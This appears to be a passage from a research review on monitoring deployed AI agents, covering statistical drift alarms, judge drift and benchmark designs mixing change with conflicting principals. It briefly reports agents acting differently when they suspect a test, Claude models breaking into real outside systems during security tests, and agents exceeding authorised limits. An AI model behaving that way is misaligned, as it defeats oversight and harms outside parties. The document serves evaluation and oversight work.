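Utah's plan depends on having enough people to check the AI and some way of knowing when it is wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that both are common difficulties. It draws on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers.

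Participants had trouble detecting drift and lacked reliable answers to check an AI's outputs against. One of the reviewed papers notes that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. In Utah, physicians provide an answer for every case at first but only for a sample in the third stage, so the pilot will have the least evidence about the AI's errors in the stage where it has the most freedom.

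Participants also said human review is hard to expand as a system gains users. Checking 10% of prescriptions takes 20 reviews a week when there are 200 prescriptions, but 2,000 when there are 20,000. Using another AI as the reviewer would be cheaper, but someone would have to check that the two systems don't make the same mistakes. Rapid releases from vendors add to the work because a company has to check new features before it can rely on its earlier monitoring.

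Incentives are another obstacle. Participants said that companies have little reason to report incidents and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Utah addresses the first problem by making reporting a condition of the pilot. Companies must report severe adverse events within 24 hours, and independent auditors review records with patients' identities removed. The state learns more this way than it would from voluntary reporting, but it still relies on the company to recognise many of the problems.

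Rao and colleagues collected people's views and did not measure how often each obstacle occurs or how much harm it causes. Their workshops took place in spring 2025, so some monitoring tools have probably improved since. Even with better tools, people will still have to decide how much worse an agent's results must become before someone intervenes. Participants called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, but were still asking how to set the baseline for measuring deviations.

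## Statistical alarms for a change in a deployed agent's behaviour

After a staged release like Utah's, overseers can keep monitoring an agent with a statistical alarm. The alarm combines results as they arrive and goes off when the evidence of a change passes a threshold. Without one, overseers may react to bad luck or explain away a real decline.

The results can come from two kinds of measurement. In fixed-question monitoring, the overseers give the agent the same test questions at regular intervals. The tasks stay the same, so a lower score points to a change in the agent or in the grading. Scores for live work also reflect changes in users and tools. If a booking agent succeeds less often in December, the agent may have become worse, but the restaurants may also be fuller. Using both measurements helps to separate these explanations:

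| Fixed questions | Live work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The agent has changed |
| Same | Worse | Users, tools or other parties have changed, or the questions miss the agent's new weakness |
| Worse | Same | The agent has changed in a way that current users rarely encounter |

### Asking the same questions again

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June on the same questions, while GPT-3.5 improved. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when the researchers repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed at most 7.0% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's drop.

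Models still change while their names stay the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) explains that a provider can change how it delivers the same model, for example with new safety filters or default settings, or can substitute another model under the same name. Neither change is visible in the response, so the results of a safety audit can become outdated without anyone noticing. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that a company's compliance documents may then describe a model that its customers no longer receive.

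Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has been updated from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned these probabilities. The method also can't show whether the updated model performs worse at its task.

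Kaplan measured how large a change in behaviour must be for a set of questions to detect it. One set tested whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Two samples of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a drop of that size is weak evidence of drift. The smallest drop the questions could reliably detect was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. Halving these minimums would take four times as many questions.

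Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model scored only 1.2 points lower than a version trained on good advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it scored 30.4 points lower. A company that switches off its agent's reasoning to save money should therefore run the test questions with reasoning off too. In a preliminary trial covering seven kinds of behaviour, two changed clearly but the overall score did not, which is a reason to report each kind separately.

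These experiments used two small models and deliberate retraining, so they don't show how often ordinary updates cause such drift. An agent may also recognise repeated questions as a test and behave differently, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in Vending-Bench.

### The cumulative-sum alarm

Checking repeatedly for a change makes a false alarm more likely. If each weekly comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 comparisons have a 64% chance of at least one. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested the common method of repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation. The method gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

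A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence instead. Suppose an agent normally fails 5% of its tasks, and its overseers want to know if the rate rises to 15%. Each result changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the higher rate:

Failure: ln(0.15 / 0.05) = +1.10

Success: ln(0.85 / 0.95) = −0.11

The alarm then works as follows:

1. The total starts at zero.
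2. After each task, add 1.10 for a failure or subtract 0.11 for a success.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total reaches 9.2, raise the alarm.

At the normal failure rate, these steps lower the total by an average of 0.05 per task, so it usually stays near zero. At a 15% failure rate, they raise it by an average of 0.07 per task, and it takes roughly 130 tasks to reach 9.2. The agent fails about 20 of those tasks, 13 more than it would have before the change. Without the reset, the total would be around −51 after 1,000 tasks at the normal failure rate, and it would take about 720 tasks at the higher rate to return to zero.

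The threshold of 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000, and it guarantees an average of at least 10,000 tasks before a false alarm. Even so, if the average were exactly 10,000, there would be roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 tasks. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that this choice of threshold can be "very conservative" for a cumulative sum, so the true average is probably much longer. Overseers who know the normal failure rate can simulate the alarm and choose a lower threshold, which shortens the delay in detecting a real change.

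The calculation assumes that the overseers know both failure rates and that tasks are independent. If failures rise only to 8%, the total still tends to fall, and the alarm could take thousands of tasks to go off. If a booking site goes down and nine tasks fail in a row, the alarm goes off even though the agent hasn't changed.

Some alarms apply similar methods within a single task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses cumulative sums to decide when to interrupt an agent and return it to an earlier checkpoint. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) stops runs that are likely to fail. On one dataset, this kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. These alarms can catch a bad run, but they don't show whether bad runs have become more common.

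### E-detectors: fair bets against the agent

Shin and colleagues introduced the e-detector, which keeps the guarantee on false alarms under weaker assumptions. It works like a gambler who, before every task, bets a new dollar that the agent has become worse and leaves all earlier winnings in play. Each failure triples the value of every bet, and each success multiplies it by 0.895. The natural logarithms of these multipliers are 1.10 and −0.11. At a 5% failure rate the bets are fair, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1.

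Let M be the combined value of all the bets. (The cumulative sum uses only the most valuable one.) Fair bets give the gambler no expected profit, and after τ tasks the gambler has staked τ dollars. If the agent hasn't changed, then for any rule about when to stop:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

If the alarm goes off when M reaches 10,000, the left side is at least 10,000, so the average number of tasks before a false alarm is also at least 10,000.

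This argument requires only that, before the change, the chance of failure on the next task never exceeds 5%, given everything that has happened so far. The tasks need not be independent, and the failure rate could vary, for example between 1% and 5% from day to day. An outage would still violate the condition, because one failure during an outage makes the next far more likely.

The overseers also don't need to know how high the failure rate will rise. They can average three e-detectors designed for rises to 10%, 15% and 30%, because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. If the rate rises to 15%, the 15% detector may have to reach 30,000 to bring the average up to 10,000, which adds about 16 tasks to the delay. Using the highest of the three instead of their average would not, in general, preserve the guarantee.

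Shin and colleagues tried the method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results don't fit a simple statistical model. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

An e-detector for failures still needs a figure for the normal failure rate. A conformal test martingale uses a sample of earlier cases instead. It gives each new case a score for strangeness, such as the gap between a prediction and the true value, and ranks it among the earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A gambler who bets on unusually high or low ranks then has no expected profit, and the gambler's wealth W obeys Ville's inequality:

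P(W ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

With c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. An average of 10,000 tasks between false alarms is a weaker guarantee, because it can hold even when a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. The stricter guarantee usually slows detection, especially when the change comes late. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) offers both options in one algorithm.

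Conformal martingales assume that, before any change, the order of the cases carries no information. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback. A standard martingale can also raise an alarm when the mix of users changes, even if the system serves the new users equally well.

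*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces these unnecessary alarms by adding a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. When the second monitor detects a shift, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. It then raises the alarm only if the system's errors still look unusual. If the main monitor goes off and the second doesn't, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. If both go off, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work.

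In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases, but the system's predictions remained as reliable as required. The standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. In a test with images, WATCH raised no alarm when the brightness changed mildly, but did when the change was severe.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detected harmful changes, compared with methods that track prediction errors directly. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm:

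| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of any false alarm | Tracking errors, same limit | WATCH, average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm | Tracking errors, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, its advantage was small on medical spending and absent on bike sharing. The reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't explain WATCH's speed, since a standard martingale took 115 cases on medical spending under the stricter guarantee. The tests covered neural networks making predictions from tables and images, with the correct answer available for each case. Agents do longer and more varied work, and Prinster and colleagues leave them to future research.

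### Monitoring by betting

All these methods require someone to choose in advance what to measure. This is difficult for written work, because a change might affect accuracy, length, tone or something nobody has thought of. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to measure as the data arrive. Before each new case, the monitor uses past cases to pick a feature that may have changed. It then bets that the new case will show more of this feature than the average of 30 calibration cases from before the change. It can pick a different feature each time, as long as it does so without using the new case or the calibration cases.

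In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Among the learning monitors, the fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, which soon included whether each review mentioned ambience. It was only slightly slower than a monitor given the average difference between the old and new reviews in advance. A fixed monitor that used a written description of the shift was slow, probably because the description didn't translate well into the numbers the monitor used to represent text. In two experiments with bird photographs, the fastest monitor averaged the language-model method with one that tested for any broad change.

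The guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as the number of calibration cases grows. In simulations, 30 cases were enough to keep the average time before a false alarm at or above its target. With 10 cases, the average fell below the target when the target was 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues also used real notes from an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct. They built test streams from rheumatology notes written up to 60 days before and after a known update. The learning monitors again detected the change sooner than the fixed ones, but the update was mostly an improvement. Doctors had less unnecessary material to remove, and many said the notes were better organised. An alarm for any change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to switch the scribe off automatically. An alarm that counts only failures would ignore an improvement like this, but it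 could miss a new kind of harm that nobody had defined as a failure.

### Missing outcomes and changing judges

The delay of 130 tasks includes only tasks with known outcomes. If people check one task in ten, the agent attempts about 1,300 tasks before the alarm goes off and fails about 195 of them. If it takes six weeks to learn whether a task succeeded, the alarm is delayed by another six weeks. Complaints arrive sooner but are a poor substitute, because satisfied users rarely write in.

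*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a second model. In a test on a question-answering model, harder questions began at step 200. The second model's labels shortened the average time to an alarm, and false alarms stayed below the 15% target. More accurate labelling models gave more precise estimates.

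A model that labels or judges the work can also change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of proposals changed 59% of the selection in the top 30%. The new judge also gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A similar update to the judge of an agent's work might trigger a false alarm, or it might hide a real decline by giving almost every task the same score.

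Constant biases in a judge are less of a problem, since Kaplan argues that they largely cancel when the same judge scores the agent before and after a change. *Who Drifted* checks for changes in the judge by having it repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If the scores on these items shift, the judge has changed. An alarm based on the same betting principle went off on only 3% of unchanged streams. It detected 97% of the judge changes in one dataset and between 83% and 100% in the other, depending on the type of change.

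### Separate alarms for separate groups

An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 15% for a tenth of an agent's users and doesn't change it for the rest. The overall rate rises only to 6%, so the cumulative sum still tends to fall. A separate alarm for the affected group would go off after about 130 of that group's tasks, or about 1,300 of the agent's tasks overall.

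The effect on false alarms depends on whether the groups share tasks. If each task belongs to only one of ten groups, the gambler still stakes one new dollar per task, so ten alarms with a threshold of 9.2 still guarantee an average of at least 10,000 tasks before any of them gives a false alarm. However, they detect a change that affects all groups more slowly, because each alarm receives only some of the results. Adding an overall alarm solves this, but it doubles the gambler's stakes, so every threshold has to rise by 0.7, which adds about ten tasks to each alarm's delay.

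When one task affects several stakeholders, separate alarms cost more. A restaurant booking can succeed for the guest and fail for the restaurant, so each needs a result for every task. The table shows the effect of giving each stakeholder an alarm for a rise in failures from 5% to 15%:

| Number of stakeholders | Guaranteed average before any false alarm, threshold 9.2 | Threshold needed to guarantee 10,000 tasks | Approximate delay with that threshold |
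|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tasks | 9.2 | 131 tasks |
| 3 | 3,333 tasks | 10.3 | 147 tasks |
| 10 | 1,000 tasks | 11.5 | 164 tasks |

Using ten alarms can produce ten times as many false alarms, but raising the threshold prevents this and adds only about 33 tasks to the detection delay. The guarantee holds even if the stakeholders' results are correlated, because it relies only on the fact that an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

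Groups may also have different normal failure rates, as Seshadri and colleagues found for speakers of two varieties of English. If the groups shared a baseline, an alarm for the group with more failures might go off repeatedly without any change in the agent. If each group had its own baseline, that alarm would go off only if the service got worse, so overseers would have to compare the groups directly to find the existing gap.

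## How the cases compare, and how one test could combine change and conflict

Each case so far keeps some part of the agent's world fixed. The table shows which part, and what can serve as a control condition in that case.

| Case | What changes | Is the agent told? | Whose interests count | Control condition | Who or what grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | Messages, bookings and deadlines during a run | Yes, mostly by notification | One user | Same scenarios without noise, or without the time cost of thinking | Code, with a language model for free text |
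| AdaExploreBench | The hidden rule that sets payoffs | Only that it might change | One employer | Same episodes with a fixed rule | A formula |
| MCPEvol-Bench | Tools, between versions | Yes, in the new descriptions | One user | Same tasks with the original tools | A language model, compared with human rankings |
| τ²-bench | The customer's phone | Only if the customer reports it | The customer, within a company's written rules | Same faults with no customer | Code |
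| Muses-Bench | Nothing outside the conversation | Not applicable | Several principals, under a stated policy | One user at a time | Mostly code |
| MAMUBench | A shared resource runs down | Partly, through shared records and messages | Several people with one agent each | One agent for everybody | Formulas, with a language model judging consent |
| Magentic Marketplace | Offers from businesses | Yes, in messages | Only customers, though businesses have agents too | Simple buying rules as a baseline | A formula |
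| Vending-Bench 2 | Demand, suppliers and deliveries, plus rivals in the Arena | Partly, by email and through sales | The machine's owner | None for unreliable suppliers; solo runs for the Arena | Final bank balance |
| EverydayBench | The live web | Only by the pages it reads | One user | Old answers graded again, and fresh runs | Code and a language model |
| Utah pilot | Patients, and perhaps the model | No | Patient, physician, company and state | None | Physicians |
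| Statistical alarms | The agent, its users or its tools | No | Anyone with a separate alarm | Results from before the change | People or a labelling model |

Several cases change the conditions but give the agent only one person to please. Few require the agent to discover a change for itself while serving people who want different things. AdaExploreBench covers the discovery without the conflict, while Muses-Bench covers conflict in an otherwise stable environment. In MAMUBench, the shortage exists from the start rather than appearing partway through. The Vending-Bench Arena comes closer because suppliers can fail without warning while rivals compete, but each agent answers to one owner. Vending-Bench and the Utah pilot are the most like real use but have the weakest controls.

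The pattern holds beyond these cases. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks based on the papers describing them. Conditions changed during the task in 39 benchmarks, and 27 had parties with conflicting interests. If the two features were unrelated, about two benchmarks would have both. The true number is probably higher, because about half of the benchmarks with any of the study's six organisational features had more than one. Where parties had conflicting interests, the most common conflict involved an attacker, and only three benchmarks involved a negotiation.

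Both features are more common in less prominent work. Among 523 conference benchmarks that looked organisational or game-based, 34% had a changing environment and 37% had some kind of incentive.

### Recent tests that come close

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a job for one simulated working day. Language models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority, while scripted events disrupt the work. In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The show's advertiser wants to know what will happen, but the agent may not offer her another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one of three runs and made the offer too early in the other two.

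Across all 100 tasks, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with the information they had, but only 69.7% of the checks where the right action depended on other people. The two groups contain different checks, so the gap doesn't show how much the disruption or the conflict contributed. To separate these effects, the researchers could repeat the same day once without a network broadcast and once with an advertiser who is happy to wait.

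*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses a more tightly controlled test. An agent negotiates for one person against a scripted counterparty over matters such as refunds and deposits. In 30% of situations, the person tightens the agent's limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that 17 open-weight models reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. A rule-based agent with the same information never broke the new limit, so the models had the information they needed to follow it.

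The situations with a tightened limit differ in other ways from those without one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the change. Liu runs every situation with a cooperative counterparty as a control, but even that counterparty wants a different price. The agent also has only one principal.

Two other tests each lack one element. Pan, Lian and colleagues' *Business Arena* (2026) has an agent run an online shop while rivals change their prices and supplier costs shift, but it scores only the shop's final net worth. In Kim, Agichtein and colleagues' *When the Plan Changes* (2026), a team's objective changes and only some members are told, but the whole team wants the same thing. Change and conflict have therefore been tested together, but it is still hard to tell what combining them adds to the difficulty of each alone.

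### One dinner in four versions

A test could measure this by running every task in four versions: with no change or conflict, with only change, with only conflict, and with both. Suppose Maya and Tom share a booking agent and ask it for the cheapest suitable table at seven. Maya sets a limit of $40 per person, and a written rule gives her the final decision on price. Two restaurants, the Harbour and the Mill, have tables.

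The versions differ in the Harbour's price and in Tom's message. Without the change, the Harbour's listing shows $45 from the beginning. With the change, the listing shows $36 when the agent first reads it, and the price then rises to $45 without notice. The booking tool quotes the current price before the agent confirms, so an attentive agent can notice the increase. Without conflict, Tom says $40 is fine. With conflict, he says he would rather eat at the Harbour, even for $50.

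The Mill costs $38 throughout, so it is the right booking in all four versions, and ordinary code can check the result. Zhu and colleagues likewise kept the final problem identical with and without a correction.

With both difficulties, the conflict is hidden at first, because the Harbour at $36 suits everyone. The price rise brings it into the open, and Tom's message gives the agent an excuse to confirm the booking at $45. The combination could therefore do more damage than the two separate losses suggest. Suppose the success rates are:

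| | Wishes agree | Wishes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Price stays the same | 80% | 65% |
| Price rises | 70% | 40% |

The change alone lowers the success rate by 10 points, and the conflict alone lowers it by 15. If these losses added up, the agent would succeed 55% of the time with both. It succeeds only 40% of the time, which is 15 points lower. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction. It also appears if we assume that each difficulty removes a fixed proportion of successes. The expected rate would then be 0.80 × (0.70/0.80) × (0.65/0.80), or 57%, and the shortfall would be 17 points.

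In other tasks, the person with the last word should be the one who wants to spend more, so that an agent can't pass by always choosing the cheapest table. The test also needs the written rule, because without it there would be no single correct booking for the verifier to check against.

The simulated Tom also has to stick to his role. If he accepted Maya's limit, the run would no longer contain the conflict it was meant to include. *CoworkerBench* discards any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as written, and the same check would work here.

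The log should also record whether the agent saw the new price before it confirmed. *When the Plan Changes* makes this distinction with two agents that are repairing a water network when their orders change. One replies "Understood" but carries on, while the other has lost its connection and never receives the new orders. Their actions look the same, but the first needs to act on what it knows and the second needs the information. Similarly, a booking agent that never rereads the price has a different problem from one that reads it and sides with Tom.

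### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If they accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of size d, the number of runs in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the conditions in the comparison, where p is the success rate in each condition. A condition with a success rate near 50% adds about 0.25.

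| Effect to detect | Conditions | V | Runs in each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point difference | 2 | 0.5 | about 390 | about 780 |
| 15-point interaction | 4 | 1 | about 350 | about 1,400 |
| 10-point interaction | 4 | 1 | about 780 | about 3,100 |
| 5-point interaction | 4 | 1 | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. The interaction estimate combines the random errors of four success rates instead of two, which doubles the runs needed in each condition, and there are twice as many conditions.

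These figures assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are correlated, so running 78 tasks ten times each gives much less information than running 780 separate tasks once each. Using every task in all four versions helps, because researchers can calculate the interaction within each task and average the results. A task that is hard in every version then does little to distort the comparison.

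Current benchmarks are small by this standard. CoworkerBench runs each model three times on each of 100 tasks. With 300 runs in each of four conditions, researchers could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 16 points or larger, even if all the runs were independent.

A company with less money could run only the two versions in which Maya and Tom disagree. About 780 runs would be enough to detect a 10-point loss from the price rise. If the company's users often disagree, that may be all it needs to know, but these runs wouldn't show whether the disagreement made the price rise harder to handle.

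### When the agent thinks the test isn't real

The design depends on the agent treating Maya and Tom as it would treat real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. In four security tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

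The incidents are good evidence that models can act on a false belief about whether a test is real. They don't show how the same models would have behaved if their instructions had said the systems were real. A simulation score may therefore reflect how an agent behaves when it thinks nothing is at stake, and it could be more reckless then than it would be in real use. An agent could also be more careful in a simulation than in real use if it suspects a trap, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have been in Vending-Bench.

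An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could create a false interaction between change and conflict. A price jump just before booking is plausible, and so is a disagreement about money, but the two together may look contrived. If the agent recognises the test only when both occur, its behaviour may change only in that version. The researchers would then mistake the effect of suspicion for an effect of combining change and conflict.

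Researchers can look for this by reading the agent's reasoning, or by asking it after the booking whether it thought Maya and Tom were real, since asking earlier would plant the idea. If they dropped all the suspicious runs, the remaining runs in the four versions might no longer be comparable. For example, if stronger reasoning makes an agent more suspicious and more successful, dropping those runs would make the agent look worse mainly in the version with both difficulties.

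A more direct method is to tell the agent in half of the runs that the people are simulated. Detecting a 10-point effect on overall success would take about 390 runs with the statement and 390 without. Detecting a 10-point change in the interaction would take about 1,570 runs in each of eight conditions, or about 12,500 in total. Even then, an agent that isn't told may still suspect a simulation.

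Human ratings of realism don't settle whether a model can recognise a test either. In CoworkerBench, 54 professionals did some of the same simulated workdays and rated their realism 3.8 out of 5 on average. This is good evidence that the work resembles real jobs, but a model may recognise a test from signs that people would miss, such as the format of its instructions.

### Realism or one cause at a time

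Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that interactive tests need their own design principles. One is that the main test should include misleading feedback, partial failures and counterparties who adapt, because success under clean conditions doesn't show whether an agent can notice a problem and recover. They also want separate results for the outcome, the process and the risks. For example, an agent that books the Mill after reading Maya's private messages has reached the right outcome but has still done something wrong.

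They accept that such tests cost more and that small differences in set-up can change the scores. They also see "no universal optimum between realism and control", and recommend fixed tests when the ability being tested doesn't involve interaction. Their position is therefore compatible with simple tests, as long as nobody uses them to support claims about complicated conditions.

Simple tests are useful because a lower score has a known cause. Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks under normal conditions and then with one kind of disturbance, such as tool failures or reworded instructions. They divide the success rate under disturbance by the normal success rate and cap the result at 1. In the dinner example, this gives 0.88 for the price rise and 0.81 for the conflict.

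Liu's negotiations show how precise this approach can be. When a rule-based agent added one sentence revealing its principal's limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Nothing else in its strategy changed, so the sentence caused the whole loss. But the scripted counterparty always exploits such a disclosure, and Liu notes that current language models often don't, so the exact figure applies to a harsher opponent than most agents would meet.

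Pan and colleagues compare agents with strategies written by experts to help interpret results from a complicated market. The best expert strategy earned more than twice as much as the best of 15 models, so a lack of opportunities doesn't fully explain the models' low profits. The comparison shows how much room the models have to improve, but not how much each agent would have earned in a calmer market.

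The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether separate losses add up. If they do, two cheap tests can predict the result of the combination. Two of the benchmarks described earlier happen to contain all four conditions for a pair of difficulties, although neither pair is change and conflict. In SkillShift-Bench, the difficulties are an altered website and a pop-up. In MAMUBench's clinic, they are having separate agents and scattering the information between callers. The table gives the losses in percentage points:

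| Test | First difficulty alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillShift-Bench, skill-learning agent | 11.9 | 29.3 | 41.2 | 37.9 |
| MAMUBench clinic, Opus 5 | 12.2 | −1.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| MAMUBench clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 39.9 |

In the first two rows, adding the separate losses gives a good estimate of the combined loss, and the small differences could be due to chance. In the third row, the sum leaves out almost four-fifths of the loss. Based on the separate tests, we would expect GPT-5.6 Sol's team to book about 89% of urgent patients correctly, but it booked only 57% correctly. This is a strong reason to follow the advice in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* and report robustness only for the conditions tested.

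The clinic also suggests looking for interactions where one difficulty takes away what the agent would use to deal with the other. A coordinator copes with scattered information because every call reaches it, and separate agents lose that advantage. Tom's message could have the same effect in the dinner example. When nobody is willing to pay $45, the new price is a clear reason to stop, but Tom's offer makes that price look acceptable.

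Researchers can therefore start with single-cause tests, which take less work, and save the four-version design for pairs of difficulties that could plausibly interact. Realistic tests such as CoworkerBench can help researchers find those pairs. For example, the lost slot and the advertiser's question in the television task may interact, because together they pressure the agent to make an offer before the sales manager has replied.
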